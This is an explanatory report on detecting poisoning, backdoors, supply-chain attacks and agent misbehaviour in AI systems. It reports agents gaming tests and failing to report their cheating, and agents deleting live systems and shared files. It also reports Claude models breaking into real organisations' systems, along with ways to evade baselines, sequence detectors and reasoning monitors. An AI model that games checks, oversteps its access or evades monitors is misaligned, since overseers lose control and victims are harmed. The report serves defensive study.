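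Monitoring the sources is more likely to catch poisoning, because the attacker has to put the 250 documents somewhere. A team can look for an odd phrase that suddenly appears in many documents, a group of new accounts that post similar texts, or a burst of edits just before a scheduled download. These signs are weak if the attacker spreads the documents across many websites and over many months.

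Ward and colleagues also recommend checksums, audit trails and version control for data. A checksum shows whether a dataset has changed since its owner computed the checksum, so it can reveal tampering during a download but not poison that was already there. Version control records when each document was added, so if a source later turns out to be malicious, the team can work out which models trained on it.

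### Malicious code in model files

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The first defence is ordinary malware scanning, which can list the operations in a file without running them and flag any that a model doesn't need, such as starting a shell. A company can avoid much of the risk by accepting only formats limited to numbers and labels.

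A code scanner can't find a backdoor in a poisoned model's weights, because they are just numbers, as in any other model. Hash checks and signatures don't find one either. A hash check shows that a file matches the one its publisher listed, and a signature shows that someone with the publisher's private key signed it. A harmful file can pass both if the publisher is malicious or an attacker has taken over the publisher's account.

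### The LiteLLM package

This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, the gateway software whose servers attackers also probe. Developers install it from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Datadog Security Labs stresses that the attackers compromised the real package instead of publishing a look-alike. The attack was part of a campaign that had already compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their build process, and its compromise exposed the credential for publishing new versions on PyPI.

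The attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway program and ran only when another program imported it. In version 1.82.8, installing the package was enough for the malicious code to run, because the package added a file that Python runs every time it starts.

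The extra file also led to the attack's discovery. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin for the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine without the engineer asking for it. Because of a bug, the malware started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until the machine crashed. The engineer traced the crash with the help of Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported the malware to PyPI and LiteLLM.

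According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine stopped further downloads 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. The clock times in the middle rows below assume that PyPI counted from the first upload.

| 24 March 2026, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
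| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 16:15 | A formal security advisory appears |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The time of the advisory comes from a copy that Openwall (2026) posted. A company that waited for the advisory would have learned of the attack more than five and a half hours after the first upload.

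The response was fast, at two and a half hours, but people and programs downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that period. The attackers apparently tried to delay the response. FutureSearch reports that someone used the owner's GitHub account, which the attackers had probably taken over, to close the public warning, while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. PyPI received 13 reports, and without the bug the first might have come much later.

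The appliance company could have protected itself by specifying an exact version of LiteLLM and its hash, so that its computers kept installing the old version. LiteLLM says that its official Docker image was unaffected because it fixed its versions in this way. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Comparing the new file with the source code would also have helped, because GitHub had no matching release. Checking the file against the hash listed on PyPI would not have helped, because the attackers had uploaded it with a valid credential.

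PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that refuses any package published in the last few days. Three days would have been more than enough in this case. But a cooldown delays security fixes too, and attackers sometimes try to exploit a new flaw within days, so the company needs an exception for urgent updates. A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware first, though researchers who scan new packages can do this without running them on a machine that holds real keys.

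Malware scanners also have gaps. *(A)iSpy*, a July 2026 paper by Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, reported that five scanners had missed a trojan in machine-learning runtime software, the programs that run models. The researchers attribute this to a lack of public detection rules for such software. They built the trojan themselves, so the test shows a weakness in the scanners but not that attackers are using it.

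### Testing a model for backdoors

To find a backdoor in the weights, a company has to examine the model's behaviour. The difficulty is that it doesn't know the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that they developed at Microsoft to recover it. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often repeat the examples that poisoned them, trigger included.
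2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score for a fragment *x* is the average, over the questions *p*, of

*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δE*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*),

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the fragment while processing the question. *E* is mainly entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next words. *D* measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model largely separates it from the question, becomes almost certain what to write and abandons its usual answer. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

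The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and in the smallest model tested, a single bar was enough to set off the backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a certain phrase. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate as high as about 20 percent. The team itself had planted well-known backdoors in 45 of the 47 poisoned models, so attackers' models may be harder to detect.

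The scanner needs the model's files, so the appliance company couldn't use it on its provider's model. It works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase and always produces the same output. Its last step used one test for the fixed sentence and another for insecure code, so an operator would need a suitable test for other kinds of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches of its trigger.

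*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter rather than by a set phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the trigger. The experiment used a single setting and not the full scanner, but it suggests that some models reveal very little about their triggers in freely generated text. Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. In that case, this kind of scanner has nothing to reconstruct.

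### Recognising known bad files

Once somebody has found a malicious file, other defenders should be able to recognise it. In March 2026 Krawczyk and colleagues proposed a shared collection of indicators of compromise for AI, including the hashes of malicious model files, the names of the repositories that hosted them and the network addresses linked to them. They give examples from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They also want new kinds of indicators, such as suspicious weights, unusual patterns in a dataset and altered training scripts.

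An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, so Krawczyk and colleagues also discuss hashes that are similar when the files are similar. Fuzzy hashing compares parts of files. Deep hashing extracts features, such as a model's structure or patterns in its weights, and turns them into a string of ones and zeros. Two strings can be compared by their Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where they differ. For example, if two models have the strings 10110010 and 10110110, the distance is 1, so the second model may be a modified copy of the first.

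Krawczyk and colleagues review these methods but don't test them on malicious models. A likely problem is that thousands of harmless models are modified copies of the same few open ones, so a backdoored version of a popular model would resemble the original and all its harmless copies, as well as other backdoored versions.

The security researcher David Bianco's *pyramid of pain* ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, which helps in judging how long each will remain useful. The table lists indicators from easiest to hardest to change. Most examples come from the LiteLLM case.

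| Indicator | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Hash of the malicious package | Change one byte |
| Network address | A server linked to malicious models on Hugging Face | Rent another server |
| Domain name | The domain that imitated LiteLLM's | Register another |
| Trace on a machine | The file that runs whenever Python starts | Hide the code elsewhere, as in version 1.82.7 |
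| Tool | The program that steals credentials | Write or buy a new one |
| Method | Publishing through a stolen credential and collecting keys from whoever installs the package | Find another way to attack |

Similarity codes would make a file harder to disguise than a plain hash does, because the attacker would have to change much more of the file. Even a list of known prompt injection sentences is easy to evade, since an attacker can reword a sentence in seconds.

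Ward and colleagues have adapted Bianco's pyramid to AI. From bottom to top, their layers are data integrity, system performance, adversarial tools, adversarial inputs, data provenance, and the attacker's tactics and methods. The order is less convincing than Bianco's because some layers are things to protect, not indicators that an attacker can change. Checksums, for example, belong to the lowest layer, but their usefulness depends on the list they are on. An attacker can evade a list of known bad files by changing a byte, but it is much harder to get an altered file onto a list of approved ones. That is why pinning LiteLLM's version and hash would have blocked the malicious package before anyone knew it was malicious.

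## Why is abnormal model behaviour hard to define?

Defenders can check a file's hash against an approved list, but nobody could list everything a support assistant might reasonably say or do. Many defenders therefore try to learn what the assistant normally does and look for departures. Network security has tried this approach for decades, with limited success.

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few operators used machine learning to find intruders in their networks, although it worked well in other fields and researchers had written a great deal about it. Their central point was that an anomaly detector finds unusual activity, while the operator wants to find malicious activity. They gave several reasons why that gap is hard to close:

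- Machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually gets only examples of normal traffic.
- Errors are expensive. A bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
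- There is a "semantic gap" between the detector's output and what the operator needs to know. An alert that traffic is unusual doesn't explain what happened or whether it matters.
- Network traffic varies enormously, even when nothing is wrong.
- Researchers had little realistic public data with which to test their detectors.

Examples of attacks are easier to get for AI systems. The appliance company can attack its own assistant with thousands of injections and label the results. But a detector trained on such examples can fail on unfamiliar text, as happened in Liu's tests, so the company still needs a way to notice new kinds of attack. Errors are also still harmful, because a false alarm can delay an honest customer's refund.

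Variety is an even bigger problem in a chat window than on a network, because customers can type anything. Other parts of an AI system, such as the programs on the gateway, vary much less. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow target, and the gateway is a narrower target than the conversation.

The semantic gap has narrowed because a language model can now describe what an agent did, but the description can still miss what makes the action abnormal. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a command that a coding agent had run during a test. The agent was supposed to repair a fault, and the command listed the project's history, which happened to contain the finished repair. Claude rated the command as routine and recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

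### Three meanings of abnormal

People call behaviour abnormal when it is statistically rare, when it breaks a stated rule, or when an attacker caused it. These often occur together, but any combination is possible.

Suppose the appliance company gives its assistant a third tool, which emails order summaries. The assistant sends several hundred a day, and the company lets it send them to any address a customer types.

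| How often | Rule | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Permitted | Emails a customer their order summary | Follows a hidden instruction and emails a customer's order summary to the attacker |
| Common | Forbidden | Regularly skips the photo that the refund rules require | Skips the photo for hundreds of people who copied a trick from a forum |
| Rare | Permitted | Answers its first question in Welsh | Tells an attacker which tools it has |
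| Rare | Forbidden | Refunds a whole batch of kettles that nobody complained about | Issues a £240 refund to someone who asked about a delivery |

A detector that looks for rare events would flag everything in the last two rows, including the question in Welsh. It would miss the skipped photos because they are common. If the company had built its baseline from those records, the detector would treat a refund without a photo as normal.

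The hijacked email is the hardest case. The assistant uses the same tool and template as in every other summary, and although the attacker's address is new to the log, so are most customers' addresses. The email also breaks no rule. The company could catch it with a stricter rule that lets the tool send a summary only to the address stored with the order, but it would then have to turn away honest customers who have changed their email address.

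### What unsettles a baseline

A language model can give different answers to the same question because the software that runs it usually picks each word partly at random, so an analyst can't treat every change in an answer as a sign of tampering. Zhang and colleagues point out that faults in ordinary software tend to have explicit symptoms, such as an error message, while an attack on a language model may show only in what an answer means in its context.

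Open-ended requests add to the variety. Most conversations with the support assistant are about parcels and refunds, but customers also ask whether a kettle is safe for a baby's bottle or ask for help complaining to the courier. A month of records will contain many requests that occur only once, most of them harmless.

A model update can change many behaviours at once. A new version might look up an order twice before each refund, or write longer answers. Before switching, the company could replay a few thousand saved conversations on the new version, using simulated tools, and build a new baseline from the results. This works only if the provider lets customers choose when to switch.

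Drift is slower. Zhang and colleagues list several causes: the questions change over time, the system learns from users' feedback, someone refreshes the document index, or someone changes a setting. If the company updates its baseline to keep up with drift, an attacker can exploit the updates. Suppose the assistant issues 30 refunds a day, and the company gets an alert whenever a day's total is more than 20 percent above the average of the previous seven days. An attacker adds fraudulent refunds so that the total grows by 3 percent a day. Each day's total is then

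7 / (1.03⁻¹ + 1.03⁻² + … + 1.03⁻⁷) ≈ 1.12

times the recent average, so the alert never fires. After 60 days the assistant issues 30 × 1.03⁶⁰ ≈ 177 refunds a day. A baseline fixed at 30 would have raised the alarm on the seventh day, but it would also raise one on every busy day after Christmas.

An attacker may also be active before the company starts measuring. If somebody was already collecting order summaries during the baseline month, the detector will treat those emails as normal. The company can reduce this risk by investigating a sample of the records first, though the hijacked email in the table would probably pass that check too.

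Agents that work together can shift their own baseline of normal behaviour by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

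Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, and 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A detector that compares each agent with the other agents would flag the first cheat as unusual but not the hundredth, because cheating would be common by then.

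### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Vaid's agents cheated although nobody was attacking them. Other tests have found that most leading models do the same, at very different rates. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others from a Ukrainian news report on the test, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

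| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | InternetUA |

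The rates are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. To the other team, this would have looked like sabotage.

Cheating rates for three models from one developer range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a company can't assume that a baseline for one model fits another from the same supplier. These rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, because the scenarios give them an opportunity to cheat.

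The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the scope of the task or banned by the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 percent in AISI's cybersecurity tests and Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 9.1 percent, over 475 runs each. Most models didn't report any wrongdoing when asked afterwards.

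Evidence from ordinary use is less systematic. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 17.2 percent involve destructive actions and 6.6 percent unauthorised access. A language model sorted the complaints and nobody has verified them. The total number of tasks is also unknown, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide something, as an intruder would also do.

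An agent can do a lot of damage while following an ordinary request. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in December 2025. A coding agent told to fix a routine bug chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

The most serious of these cases come from tests at Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

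Claude Mythos 5 opened a PyPI account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. The victims' logs would presumably have looked much the same if the attacker had been a human criminal.

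In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

### Hijacked or misbehaving?

In the first hour after an alarm, the appliance company may not need to know whether an attacker is directing its assistant or the assistant is misbehaving on its own, because it should suspend the refund tool in either case. It then has to decide whether to look for a malicious document and other victims or to change the model or its instructions, and that choice depends on the cause.

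The complete input is the best place to start. If it contains an instruction that matches the action, such as a case note that orders a refund, the model was probably hijacked. If it contains no such instruction, misbehaviour is more likely, although a backdoor trigger is also possible.

The company can then test its explanation by running the conversation again. Suppose engineers replay the £240 refund 40 times with a dummy refund tool. With case note 881 in the input, the model calls the tool 31 times. Without the note it never does, so the note caused the refund. If the model had still called the tool nine times without the note, the note would still be suspicious, but the assistant would also be faulty. This test needs the complete input and the same version of the model. It also can't show intent, since an angry customer could write a note that has the same effect by accident.

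Anthropic used a similar method on its incidents. Researchers restarted each model partway through the incident and edited the evidence it was given. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the input contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had originally stopped without intervention after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so a single log can make a model look safer than it is.

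Other records can help. If the refund went to an account that appears in several other disputed cases, somebody is probably profiting from it. An agent that cheats, by contrast, tends to do so in service of its assigned task, as the Claude models did throughout the four incidents. Bollinger and colleagues recommend comparing a system's reports to its operators with what it did.

The model's written reasoning is a less reliable signal. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning after the event, and they caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's other new monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents.

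### Distance in embedding space

Zhang and colleagues suggest turning each input into an embedding and measuring how far it lies from past harmless questions. They mention ordinary straight-line distance. *Mahalanobis distance* is a common alternative that allows for the fact that normal inputs vary more in some directions than in others:

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)).

Here *x* is the new embedding, *μ* is the average of the normal ones, and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the coordinates vary and whether they vary together.

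Suppose each question has only two coordinates. The average is (5, 5), the standard deviation is 2 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, and the two vary independently. The formula then simplifies to

*D* = √(((*x*₁ − 5) / 2)² + ((*x*₂ − 5) / 0.5)²).

| Question | Position | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long question about a rare spare part | (8.0, 5.0) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
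| A request for the assistant's instructions | (5.0, 6.5) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 2, straight-line distance flags the harmless question and misses the suspicious one. Mahalanobis distance classifies both correctly because it accounts for questions differing often along the first coordinate but rarely along the second. Stateful detection also uses distances, but to find queries unusually close to earlier ones.

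Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and seldom form a single cluster. Texts about parcels, refunds and manuals may each form their own cluster, and the average of all three could lie in an empty region between them. Attackers can also write text that resembles normal text. The embedding of a case note that says "please issue the refund today" lies near those of thousands of legitimate emails. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to fall outside the normal region often, but give no detection rates.

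Tests on agents' actions suggest caution about relying on outlier detection. Zhong and colleagues fitted a different outlier detector, HDBSCAN, to the actions of several coding models and used it to rank the actions of another model that had cheated. In one test, a reviewer working down the list would have read 87 actions, on average, before reaching the first cheat, compared with 29 in random order. The detector couldn't distinguish isolated oddities from a pattern that the cheating model repeated, even though the researchers already knew which actions were cheats when they chose its settings.

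### Baselines over sequences of tool calls

Tool calls vary less than conversations, so the company could learn which call usually follows which. A simple version estimates the probability of each step from past records and multiplies the probabilities along a conversation:

*P* = *P*(*a*₁ | start) × *P*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) × … × *P*(end | *a*ₙ).

Long conversations tend to have a low product even when nothing is wrong, because each step multiplies it by another probability below 1. The table therefore also gives the average per step (the geometric mean). In this example, 95 percent of conversations start with an order lookup and 1 percent with a refund. After a lookup, 10 percent continue with a refund, 5 percent continue with another lookup, and 85 percent end. After a refund, 99 percent end.

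| Conversation | Calculation | Product | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, refund | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.99 | 0.094 | 0.45 |
| Refund without a lookup | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| Five lookups in a row | 0.95 × 0.05⁴ × 0.85 | 0.000005 | 0.13 |

The lower two rows are worth checking. Five lookups may come from a stranger collecting details of other people's orders, or from someone checking on five presents they bought.

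Older research on computer programs shows that this method can detect attacks but can also be evaded. Forrest and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the short sequences of requests that programs normally make to the operating system, and found that several intrusions produced unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto (2002) showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* that an attacker can make an attack produce familiar sequences. Similarly, a malicious case note could tell the assistant to look up the order before issuing the refund, which would raise the average from 0.10 to 0.45.

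Adding details such as the amount or recipient makes imitation harder, but it also makes every sequence rarer. Timing adds little, because unusually fast or continuous activity is easy to mimic, as Bollinger and colleagues found when they interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. The experts preferred signs such as an agent doing far more than the task requires, or using sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Both signs seem sensible, but nobody has yet tested the researchers' framework on a confirmed case.

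### Written rules

A company can also state what each tool may do and have software check every call. For the support assistant, the rules might be:

- refund only an order that belongs to the logged-in customer
- ask an employee to approve any refund above £50
- send an order summary only to the address stored with the order

These rules would stop the hijacked email and the £240 refund, regardless of cause or frequency. They need no training data and still apply after a model update. An alert such as "refund above £50 without approval" also identifies what went wrong, which closes most of the semantic gap for the analyst.

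A crude check can be useful, as Anthropic's search for further incidents shows. Anthropic first filtered roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP and web addresses, which left 9.2 million (1.9 percent) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search, which used an agent to find transcripts that might have involved internet access, had missed a group that included one of the incidents.

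Rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. The AWS agent apparently had permission to delete a live system, so a permission check would not have stopped it. Dehghantanha's policy adherence rate has the same limitation, because an agent can score 100 percent against an incomplete policy.

The wording of the prompt matters too. In Anthropic's tests, the prompts said the model had no internet access but didn't say which systems it could attack. Opus 4.7 assumed a real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the test network. A firewall that blocked every outside address would have worked regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

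### Activity inside the model

When a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Two identical emails may come from different activations, so a detector that examines the activations might recognise the hijacked email.

Christiano (2022) proposed a version of this idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In its motivating example, a model predicts whether a camera will show a diamond in a vault. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the model might predict the same picture because somebody has tampered with the camera. Christiano suggested working out why the model normally produces an output, and raising an alarm when it produces the same output for a different reason. An unusual input alone wouldn't raise the alarm. At the appliance company, a refund normally depends on the customer's request and the returns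 policy, so the alarm should sound if a refund depended on an instruction in somebody else's case note.

This comes closer than the other methods to detecting what an attacker has caused. But the full proposal needs a precise explanation of why a model behaves as it does, which researchers couldn't produce for large models. They instead use statistical substitutes, such as the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations from those on trusted examples.

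Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such substitutes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used models that had learned to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another. A name in the prompt signalled the context. The detectors learned from trusted examples and then tried to flag cases where the model had switched to its other behaviour. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought the techniques might suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

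Detection was also simpler in that study than it would be with a real assistant, because the developers had trained the odd behaviour into the models and knew exactly when it should appear. A hijacked assistant may process a malicious instruction in much the same way as a legitimate one, because it is trained to follow instructions. The appliance company can't use the method unless its provider gives it access to the activations or runs the detector for it.

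### Reviewing behaviour without a list of faults

Zhong and colleagues built their tool, also called Hodoscope, to help people find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. It looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, instead of actions that are rare overall. The groups might be different models on the same test, or one model on different tasks. It works in five steps:

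1. It splits each agent's work into separate tool calls.
2. A language model summarises what each call did and why, leaving out details such as file names.
3. Another model turns the summaries into embeddings, and the software places them on a two-dimensional map.
4. The software measures how densely each group fills each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person reads examples from the areas where one group stands out, and decides whether anything is wrong.

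For *K* groups, the difference at a point *p* is

*Δ*(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − (sum of the other groups' densities at *p*) / (*K* − 1),

where *f* is the density of the group under review. If one model has a density of 0.08 at some point and two others have 0.01 and 0.03, the difference is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

The researchers measured a reviewer's effort by counting the actions the person would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

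| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, where agents rewrite missing code | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, where agents repair faults | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore reduced the effort by a factor of 6 to about 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, reading examples from the densest areas of one group worked almost as well.

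The Commit0 result revealed a real flaw in the test. The designers had removed code from each project but left the old versions in the project's history, where agents could copy them. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

The count of actions measures how quickly a reviewer reaches the first example of a known problem, not how many other problems the reviewer misses. Zhong and colleagues did the reviewing themselves in their case studies, each of which took less than ten minutes. People who know the tool and the tests less well might need longer.

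Hodoscope works less well when every group misbehaves equally, as in a network of agents that have copied the same cheat. It can also miss something that happens only once, because a single action doesn't form a cluster. The appliance company could compare conversations that had customers' notes in the input with those that didn't, and might notice that refunds without a photo were concentrated in the first group. The company would find a repeated attack this way, but probably not the first hijacked email.

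### Learning what is normal or specifying what is allowed

Supporters of learned baselines can point to Commit0, whose designers would have banned the use of the project's history if they had thought of it. People who write rules can't ban a trick they haven't imagined, and attackers look for such tricks. Rules also become harder to write as an agent's job broadens. A coding agent legitimately deletes files, installs packages and starts programs, and whether it should delete a particular file depends on what the user wanted.

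People who prefer rules can answer that a learned baseline describes what a system has done, including anything it has done wrong. It becomes outdated after an update, an attacker can shift it slowly, and it doesn't flag harmful behaviour that is common. Zhong and colleagues leave the final decision to a person for a similar reason, because different behaviour may just be a different way of working. But a person can't check every email before the assistant sends it, whereas a rule can block one in time.

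In most cases, the choice between fixed rules and a baseline should probably depend on how broad the task is. The refund and email tools each do one thing, so the company can list what they may do and block everything else. For a coding agent, it could set firm limits on the worst actions, such as deleting a live system, and use a baseline to pick which other actions someone should review.

A baseline can also help a company write better rules, but it doesn't always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several language models acting as judges. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of honest runs, the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36.3 to 43.7 percent. The share caught by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86.0 to 58.0 percent, perhaps because the model focused too much on the examples and too little on other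 ways of cheating.

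## How many false alarms can defenders afford, and how are detectors tested?

When attacks are rare, a detector can judge almost every request correctly and still raise alarms that are nearly all false, because even a small share of the harmless requests can far outnumber the attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for ordinary computer systems, and the same arithmetic applies to AI systems.

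### Bayes' rule

Suppose an AI provider receives a million requests a day, and ten of them are attacks. Its detector catches 99 percent of attacks and flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests. On an average day it raises

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

An analyst who opens one of these alarms has about a 1 percent chance of finding an attack. Bayes' rule expresses the calculation in general terms:

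*P*(attack | alarm) = *P*(attack) × *P*(alarm | attack) / [*P*(attack) × *P*(alarm | attack) + *P*(harmless) × *P*(alarm | harmless)].

*P*(attack) is the base rate, here 0.00001. Researchers call the result the detector's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are true.

Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. This low figure surprises people because they tend to overlook the base rate, which here is the one person in 10,000 who has the disease.

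Half the alarms would be true if the detector raised as many false ones as true ones. If *f* is the false positive rate, then

999,990 × *f* = 9.9, so *f* ≈ 0.0000099,

or about one harmless request in 100,000. The provider would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of a hundred. Catching the last 1 percent of attacks would barely change the precision, since it would add only one true alarm every ten days.

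Axelsson doubted that people would trust a detector even if half its alarms were true. Nobody had tested this on security staff at the time, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that they would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

Detectors for AI systems have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* reports that, at one fixed threshold, 89.3 percent of a prompt injection detector's alarms would be true if one text in ten contained an injection. That share would fall to 43.1 percent at one in 100 and to 7.0 percent at one in 1,000.

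### What a team can check

The number of false alarms that defenders can afford also depends on their staff. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each alarm can check 24 in an eight-hour day, so the provider's 1,010 daily alarms would keep 42 analysts busy. With two analysts, it can check 48 alarms a day and can afford a false positive rate of

(48 − 9.9) / 999,990 ≈ 0.000038,

or about one harmless request in 26,000. About one alarm in five would then be true.

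Most teams have little time to spare for a new detector. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large companies receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of teams couldn't keep up. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a much lower median of about 100 a day from a survey of 250 security professionals, perhaps because the survey included smaller organisations. According to *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026), the same respondents left 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60 percent said that one of those alerts had later become a serious incident. Prophet Security, which commissioned that survey, sells software for investigating alerts.

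### Alerts from the use of AI

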